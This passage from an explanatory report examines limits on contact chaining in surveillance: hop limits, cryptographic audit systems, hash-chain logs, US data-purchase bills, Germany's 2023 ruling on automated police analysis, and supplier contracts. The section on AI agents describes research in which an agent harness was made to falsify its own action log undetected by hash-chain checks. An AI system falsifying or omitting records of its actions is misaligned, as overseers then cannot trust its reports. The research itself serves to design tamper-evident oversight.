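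A limit on the number of people also has the advantage of counting everyone a search returns, whether a phone call or a software estimate linked them to the suspect. But it would have to apply to a whole investigation, or an analyst could run ten searches that each return 2,000 people. It also would not restrict scoring, so a program like SKYNET could rank 55 million phones and return only the top 2,000.

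### Proving that a search followed an order

The public can't check whether any of these limits are followed if the orders and searches are secret. Federal courts have this problem with ordinary electronic surveillance, since judges seal many cases and forbid companies to tell the people affected. One judge proposed publishing a cover sheet with a few facts about each case. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic system called AUDIT, built for the same purpose.

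When a judge issues an order, AUDIT publishes a commitment, a code that hides the order but prevents the judge from changing it later without detection. Law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to their own actions. They can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hidden contents satisfy a rule without revealing them. Courts can also jointly compute statistics, such as the total number of orders, without disclosing individual cases to each other.

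In tests, Frankle and colleagues found that AUDIT ran efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary. Stephen William Smith, a federal magistrate judge quoted by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018), called it a "proof of concept". AUDIT was not designed for contact chaining, but a similar proof could in principle show that every number a company handed over was within two hops of the seed in a sealed order, though not that suspicion of the seed was justified.

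An agency's own log needs protection too. A common method is a hash chain, which *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses to record the decisions of a system that controls what AI agents may do. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, its hash is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ)

Each hash depends on the one before, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the log could still recompute the whole chain, and this would be detectable only if an outsider had kept a copy of the latest hash.

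### Searches run by AI agents

Logging is harder when an AI agent runs the searches, because the program that carries out the agent's actions, called a harness, usually also records them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. They then made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out the AI model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, which shows only that nobody changed a record after the harness wrote it.

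Keeping a second record outside the harness made alterations much easier to detect. Dai and colleagues compared the two records and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, people who read only the harness's record noticed 37 percent of the alterations.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an organization's own log can never establish that every action followed a policy, because the log would look the same if the organization had left out a violation, though a single confirmed violation would disprove the claim. The paper adds that if a policy requires a person to approve each action, an independent record must show approval of that exact action. For contact chaining, the database would have to log each search separately from the agent, and a court or another office would have to keep its own record of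 the approved seed and hop limit. A hash chain would not have revealed the FBI's filter searches, because the software never logged them.

These studies used programming tasks and an invented case about emails, not surveillance data. Their advice is also ahead of common practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tamper-evident logs of agents' actions. But according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a U.S. government cybersecurity center still lists the integrity of such logs as a gap. That survey also warns that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. In surveillance, the log would amount to a list of everyone the government suspects. *aiAuthZ* reduces this risk by erasing the encrypted details of old entries while keeping the chain of hashes intact.

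### Where the designs fail

The designs respond differently when a seed is wrong, when software infers a link, and when the agency has bought its own copy of the data.

| Design | False seed | Inferred link | Purchased copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on isolated records | Searches from it once an official approves it | Rejects it if the rule requires a call record | Not covered |
| Private search algorithm | Has the agency investigate the seed's contacts | Privacy guarantee may fail | Covered only if the agency uses the algorithm on it |
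| Encrypted chaining protocol | Searches from it if every agency signs | Never uses it | Not covered |
| Proofs and logs | Can show who approved it | Can show it if the software logs how it made the link | No record unless the agency logs those searches too |

None of these designs can detect a false seed, because software can check that officials approved a number but not that their suspicion was justified. The chaining protocol limits the damage best, since the numbers of strangers around a false seed stay encrypted unless they also appear in other evidence. False call records are as hard to detect. Some companies' files contained them under the 2015 law, and if a file wrongly showed a call between Sam and Jude, the guard and the protocol would both accept it.

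Inferred links can weaken the private search algorithm's guarantee, which is based on the assumption that changing one person's data changes only that person's links. For example, software may link Sam to Emil because both call Ben. A change in Ben's calls could then remove the link between Sam and Emil, so the algorithm would need more noise to maintain the guarantee.

The protocol and the guard exclude inferred links by accepting only recorded calls, but this restriction applies only within their own systems. An agency could infer the same links from location data it had bought, and neither system would detect the search. NSA analysts could already get around the hop limit in a similar way by using metadata the agency collected abroad.

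An agency can avoid a software limit on chaining by not using the software. Phone companies could help enforce the limit by refusing any request that lacked all the required signatures, but only if the law let them refuse. At present, an FBI agent can obtain a customer's unencrypted records with a national security letter. The protocol would limit the FBI only if Congress made it the sole way to get second-hop records.

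## Legal limits on purchase and analysis

A law can restrict chaining when an agency acquires data or when it uses software to analyze data it already has. Recent bills in the U.S. Congress focus on acquisition and would stop agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 that police can violate people's rights by analyzing data with software, even if they obtained every record lawfully.

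### The 2024 bill on data purchases

On April 17, 2024, the House of Representatives passed the *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*. The bill would have barred police and intelligence agencies from obtaining certain records about people in the United States or Americans abroad from a third party "in exchange for anything of value". It would have covered location data, the contents of messages, and phone and internet companies' customer records.

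The ban counted a license or access fee as payment, so an agency could not avoid it by subscribing to a search tool such as Locate X. It applied no matter how many brokers had handled the data. It covered anonymized records if someone could combine them with other information to identify a person, which would have defeated ICE's argument about advertising identifiers. It also barred other government agencies from buying the data and passing it on to the police.

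The bill would also have made FISA the only way to acquire Americans' communications records inside the United States for foreign intelligence. This would probably have stopped the NSA from buying records of internet traffic, which the Fourth Amendment may not protect even after *Chatrie*.

The exceptions covered posts that people had voluntarily made public, government records and widely distributed media, background checks with written consent, and license plate readers. The last exception matters most for chaining. These cameras record where and when a car passed, so an agency could have bought the records, listed the cars that often parked near Sam's, and repeated the search with those cars, much as an analyst can with phones.

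The bill relied mainly on a ban on using the purchased data, or anything derived from it, as evidence. The ban works only if a defendant finds out about the purchase, and investigators who treat the data as a lead seldom reveal the purchase. The bill did not require an outside audit. LegiScan's *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* lists the last action as the Senate's receipt of the bill on April 18, 2024. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

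### The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026

On March 12, 2026, members of both parties introduced a much broader bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. It would restrict purchases and require a warrant for Americans' messages in Section 702 data. In *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*, a statement from Senator Mike Lee's office, Senator Ron Wyden argues that AI and the growing supply of purchasable data have outpaced privacy law.

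| | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by federal police | Barred | Barred |
| Purchases by state and local police | Barred | Allowed, with yearly public reports |
| Intelligence agencies | May not buy the covered records | May not acquire datasets that include Americans' data, with exceptions |
| License plate records | Allowed | Barred for federal police |
| Conclusions a broker has drawn from the data | Not mentioned | Barred for federal police |
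| Americans' data mixed with foreigners' | No exception | Allowed if the agency can't reasonably separate them |

The 2026 bill comes closer to regulating inferred links because its definition of personal data includes "derived data". If a broker used phone locations to list the people who probably know Sam, the FBI could not buy that list, even if the broker did not hand over the locations.

The exception for mixed data could be large. An agency would have to use all reasonable means to remove Americans' data before using the rest, but even a small failure rate would leave many Americans in a large dataset. If an intelligence agency bought records on a billion phones, 50 million of which belonged to Americans, and its filter removed 99 percent of the Americans' records, the data would still cover 500,000 Americans' phones.

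The bill would also require federal police searching such a mixed dataset to design each search to exclude Americans, and to destroy without review any American's data that came up. A separate rule would bar officers from searching personal data for a particular American without a court order, consent or a threat to that person's safety. This rule does not clearly cover a program that ranks everyone in a set of public posts, because such a program does not search for a particular person.

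The Section 702 provisions would settle the argument over the FBI's participants filter. The bill defines a query to include retrieving information from the results of an earlier search, by hand or automatically. It also covers a search that uses a foreigner's name if a significant purpose is to find information about Americans. An analyst could not avoid the rule by searching for Viktor, the foreign target in the earlier example, and having a language model describe his American contacts.

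However, the warrant requirement applies only to message contents and to other information that police would need a warrant to demand. It might not cover a bare list of the addresses that exchanged email with Viktor, because *Smith* still governs much of this metadata. The warrant requirement for Section 702 searches would therefore not by itself end one-hop chaining, though other parts of the bill would change the rules for metadata.

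The agencies would do much of the checking themselves. Federal police would continuously audit how they acquire and retain data, and anyone selling them supposedly public data would have to swear that it was public and lawfully obtained. Self-auditing can easily miss a search that the software does not record, as happened with the participants filter. The intelligence agencies would also have to report each year to Congress and PCLOB.

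The bill would also end the remaining use of the expired Section 215 rules in old investigations. Federal police would need a warrant for location data, browsing histories, chatbot records and data from cars, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, from Representative Zoe Lofgren's office.

BillTrack50 reported that by June 2026 the House version had not moved beyond referral to committees. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

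### Would a warrant rule stop useful investigations?

Supporters of the purchases, such as Senator Tom Cotton, argue that the government should be able to buy what anyone else can. Both bills would allow this for information that people have published themselves, but not for information that a company has sold. Neither purchase ban would stop brokers from selling the same data, including records of people's movements, to companies or foreign governments.

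Some members of Congress also fear that the 2026 bill would slow urgent national security investigations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replies that investigators with good reason to suspect an American could probably get a warrant, and that the bill has exceptions for emergencies. The group also cites PCLOB's 2023 finding that agencies had not shown searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as Section 702 as a whole.

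This answer works well when the government already suspects the person it wants to search for, but less well for contact chaining, which investigators use to find out whom to suspect. An agency might have probable cause against Sam but would rarely have it against Dina, who is two hops away. A warrant for the location of Sam's phone would not reveal whose phones were nearby. Strict warrant rules would therefore prevent many chains through purchased data rather than just delay them.

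Whether a warrant rule would sacrifice too much depends on what the purchases have achieved. PCLOB could test the phone-records program against twelve terrorism cases, but the intelligence agencies' advisory panel found in 2022 that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying. Until the agencies can link purchases to results, it is hard to assess the claim that a warrant rule would do serious harm. Under such a rule, investigators could still obtain ordinary call records one person at a time with subpoenas or national security letters.

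### Why Germany treats analysis as a separate intrusion

The German case began with Palantir's Gotham program. The state of Hesse bought it in 2017 and named its version hessenDATA, which joined three police databases with other sources, including call records and data from seized phones. Officials argued that scattered records had made it harder to stop the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that committed a series of murders.

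In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that laws in Hesse and Hamburg set too low a threshold for police to use such analysis to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen. Hesse passed its law in 2018, and its police used the hessenDATA system in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them for this kind of prevention. By the end of 2022, 2,099 people had access to the system. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019 but had not used it.

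The court relied on the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over how others use their personal data. German law already restricted police from using data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The judges explained that this restriction dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, so the amount of work limited what the police could learn. Software removes that limit and can combine records into a profile of someone's movements or relationships that no single record contains.

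Suppose the police have a report naming Jude, Sam's neighbor, as a witness to a traffic accident. They also have cell-tower data that places Jude's phone near Sam's, and messages from Sam's phone that mention a neighbor. They collected each item for a lawful reason, but not to find out whether Jude is Sam's accomplice. The court requires a further justification for analysis that can produce such new suspicions.

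This right belongs to everyone whose data the software processes, even if no officer sees the result. But the court accepted that the intrusion is less severe when software discards non-matching records within seconds and the police take no further action. Its position falls between the Obama administration's emphasis on unread records and the view that all automated processing is equally harmful.

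American law treats searches similarly. In 2019 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that searching Section 702 data is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes. In its later warrant ruling, the district court compared such searches to searching a phone that police have lawfully seized. Those rulings concern searches for a person's communications, while the German ruling also covers software that finds patterns without looking for anyone in particular.

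### How data, method and danger set the limit

The German court did not ban Palantir's software, but it required police to have a stronger reason for an analysis when the software can reveal more.

| What the law lets the software do | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Intrude seriously, for instance by building detailed relationship profiles from large amounts of data | Signs of an identifiable danger to life, liberty, national security or something equally important |
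| Intrude less, because the law narrows the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to a considerable interest, or an especially important interest to protect |
| Reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand | Compliance with the ordinary rules on reusing data |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts, not just general police experience. The facts must indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and which particular people may be involved. This is stricter than the NSA's seed test, which required only facts linking a phone number to a terrorist group, not signs of a coming attack.

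A legislature can lower the threshold by restricting the data. The court suggested leaving out records from especially intrusive surveillance, limiting how long the police keep data, or using only data about suspects and their close contacts. The last option resembles a one-hop limit, except that a close contact may be someone the suspect has never called.

A legislature can also restrict the methods of analysis. Searching for a specific person or fact is less intrusive than using software to look for unusual patterns. The intrusion is especially serious when software rates how dangerous someone is. Police may use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, because officers and the people affected may be unable to check how the system reached its result.

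The court also suggested capping how many matching steps the software can take before a person has to intervene. This resembles a hop limit, but it restricts only how far a search goes automatically, not how far it goes in total. Suppose each person leads to 75 new people. Three automatic steps would return 75 + 5,625 + 421,875 = 427,575 people. If an officer had to choose five people after each step, the same three steps would return 75 + 375 + 375 = 825. The officer could continue past the third step, but would have to decide each time whose connections to examine.

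An analyst would need roughly two years to read about the 25,000 people within two hops of a suspect. Under the German test, a government therefore could not defend software that does this in seconds by saying that it only speeds up work officers could realistically do by hand.

The laws failed because they set almost no limits on data or methods. In its summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the court warned that they let police create comprehensive profiles "with just one click". The court judged the laws by everything they allowed, including technology that was not yet available, which protects people from later software upgrades.

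The court relied mainly on data protection officers for checking, and they could examine cases at random. Police would have to explain in writing why they analyzed particular data and publish the general criteria they use. An auditor can review the written reasons even when the software's links are hard to reproduce.

The court did not decide whether the safeguards against AI errors were adequate, because the complainants had not argued this point in enough detail. It also left in place the separate power to analyze data when there was already a danger to certain legal interests. Hamburg's preventive power became void at once, but Hesse could keep using its own until September 30, 2023, under tighter conditions that excluded wiretap data and call records.

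### What German legislatures did next

The ruling led to more laws authorizing such analysis. Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of state and federal legislation in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. According to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (Kurz and Eickstädt, 2026), an interview with a lawyer for the civil rights group GFF, police in four states were using Palantir's software by December 2026.

GFF helped bring the original cases and later challenged several newer laws. Its *Information and resources on automated data analysis* and the interview give their status.

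| State | What happened after the ruling | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Amended its law in 2023; GFF filed a new complaint in June 2024 | Before the court |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Amended its law while a 2022 complaint was waiting | Court declined the complaint in February 2026; police may still use Gotham |
| Bavaria | Police used a Gotham-based system for at least a year without a legal basis, according to GFF; complaint filed in July 2025 | Before the court |

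GFF argues that Hesse still lets the police write essential rules that the legislature should set. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, also gave the court its views on the new law in March 2026. Its statement, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), discusses whether anyone can audit the analysis and whether police data may be used to train AI.

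Other lawyers have similar criticisms. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the court's options, particularly limits on which data the software can include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool is a serious intrusion even before anyone searches it, and that the laws set no time limits for keeping the records there. If the court agrees, legislatures would have to regulate the merged database as well as the searches.

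The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. According to junge Welt, the interior and justice ministers agreed on three bills in spring 2026, and one draft's stated reason for automated analysis was that complex investigations, such as those into terrorism, require it. GFF (2026) objected that the drafts would let private companies receive police data for AI training. Rohrbach (2026) warned in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the drafts did not stop officers from searching far too widely. In October the powers were still only planned, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

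The Bundestag moved faster on intelligence law, passing a broad reform of the rules for the foreign and domestic intelligence services on November 13, 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) criticize the new AI powers in the reform. They think the domestic service should face stricter controls than the foreign service, and that the reform fails to provide them.

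The EU's AI Act may add further controls. *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026) says that police analysis tools usually count as high-risk systems under the Act. However, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

The German experience suggests that courts can limit analysis itself, but it gives less reason to think a ruling alone will keep those limits narrow. Almost four years later, the court had not decided whether Hesse's replacement law complies.

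### The same search under different rules

The American bills and the German ruling would stop different parts of an investigation. The table assumes that federal police in the United States want to find Sam's associates, and that no exception in the bills applies. The last column shows how the German court's standards would treat the same analysis.

| What the police do | 2024 bill | 2026 bill | German standards |
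|---|---|---|---|
| Buy phone locations to see who is often near Sam | Barred | Barred | Analysis needs a justification that matches how intrusive it is |
| Buy license plate records for the same purpose | Allowed | Barred | Same |
| Buy a broker's list of Sam's likely associates | Unclear | Barred | Same |
| Score everyone in their own lawfully collected files | Not covered | Not clearly covered | Usually needs an identifiable danger, unless the law strictly limits data and methods |

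The last row shows the biggest gap in the American proposals. Neither purchase ban would have stopped Chicago's program, because it used the police department's own arrest records. German standards, however, would treat software that rates how dangerous a person is as a particularly serious intrusion.

The German standards have a different weakness, because they require a court or legislature to judge how serious an analysis is, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Auditors can more easily check whether an agency paid for data. A purchase ban combined with limits on analysis would cover more than either alone.

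### Who can check from outside

Outside review of American surveillance had weakened by 2026. In January 2025 President Trump removed PCLOB's three Democratic members, including Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, which left the board short of the three members it needs to act. Felten and LeBlanc sued. In May federal judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert-list violations in 2009, ruled that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer.

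Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August 2026 that the board could not issue new critical oversight reports. The board's staff had published a report on Section 702 that spring, but a staff report is a weaker check. The board's own earlier reports included members' votes and dissents, which showed where people who had seen the same classified evidence disagreed.

The 2026 bill would protect intelligence employees who report problems to PCLOB and let the board pay its staff more. Those changes would not help much while the board has too few members to act. It would receive the bill's yearly reports on intelligence agencies' data acquisitions but could not vote on findings.

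The FISA court can also appoint outside advisers, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"), to present arguments the government might not make. Congress expanded their role in 2015. Goitein (2026) said in Senate testimony for the Brennan Center that even after this change, the court heard only from the government in too many cases. A 2024 law narrowed the issues the advisers may address and favored former government personnel for the role. Former officials may understand the technology better, but they may also be more used to the agencies' assumptions.

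The 2026 bill has a section on appointing these advisers and giving them access to information. They need this access because they can't challenge a search tool that nobody has told the court about. Justice Department lawyers discovered the participants filter only by watching FBI staff use it, so better legal argument would need to be combined with technical inspections.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and supplier contracts

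An AI supplier can also limit surveillance by refusing to let an agency use its product for certain purposes. This became a public issue in 2026, when contract talks between Anthropic and the Department of Defense broke down. Jeramie Scott of EPIC summarizes press accounts of the dispute in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026). According to the *New York Times*, Anthropic insisted on safeguards against using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The government wanted to be able to collect and analyze "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", including their locations and web browsing.

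The disagreement therefore concerned data that an agency may be able to buy without a court order. Scott sees the disagreement as evidence that the government intends to use AI to analyze data it buys this way. The reported contract demand supports this view, but it does not show that the Pentagon was already running such searches or how it would have limited them.

Scott also cites a *New Yorker* report that Anthropic was willing to let the government use its AI on Section 702 data, which includes Americans' messages. If so, the company did not draw its line based on how private the information was. An email can reveal more than a web address, but a court had approved the procedures for the Section 702 program, while no court supervised the purchases. A company could reasonably care about that difference, but the public had no say in where it drew the line.

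The main objection to relying on suppliers to limit surveillance is that voters can't remove a company's executives. A company might restrict a lawful and useful investigation because of its own politics or commercial interests, or drop a restriction to win a contract. Elected lawmakers should decide how much surveillance a country permits, and they can hold hearings and consult the people affected.

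The objection is less convincing as an argument that companies must accept every lawful use. If one supplier turns down a contract, the government can still look for another. Companies' choices have also exposed gaps in the law. The NSA sought its first court order for bulk call records in 2006 because phone companies were nervous, and Google made police narrow their request in *Chatrie*.

But companies' choices are an unreliable safeguard, because a supplier that protects privacy in one case may profit from surveillance in another. The 2006 order led to years of secret bulk collection, and AT&T designed and sold Hemisphere.

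A contract is also hard to enforce if the supplier can't see what the agency does. A ban on "mass surveillance" would have to specify whether it covers scoring 25,000 people, or repeating one search for 25,000 people. The supplier would then need logs of those searches, but an agency might refuse to share them because they could reveal its suspects. Independent logs and cryptographic proofs could help, but both sides would have to agree to use them. The people in the data would usually not be parties to the contract, so they might be unable to enforce it in court.

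Even a well-enforced contract binds only one supplier's product. An agency could switch to a company with looser terms, or download a model and run it on its own computers. The 2026 bill's restrictions on acquiring data would apply whichever model an agency used, and Congress could change them in public.
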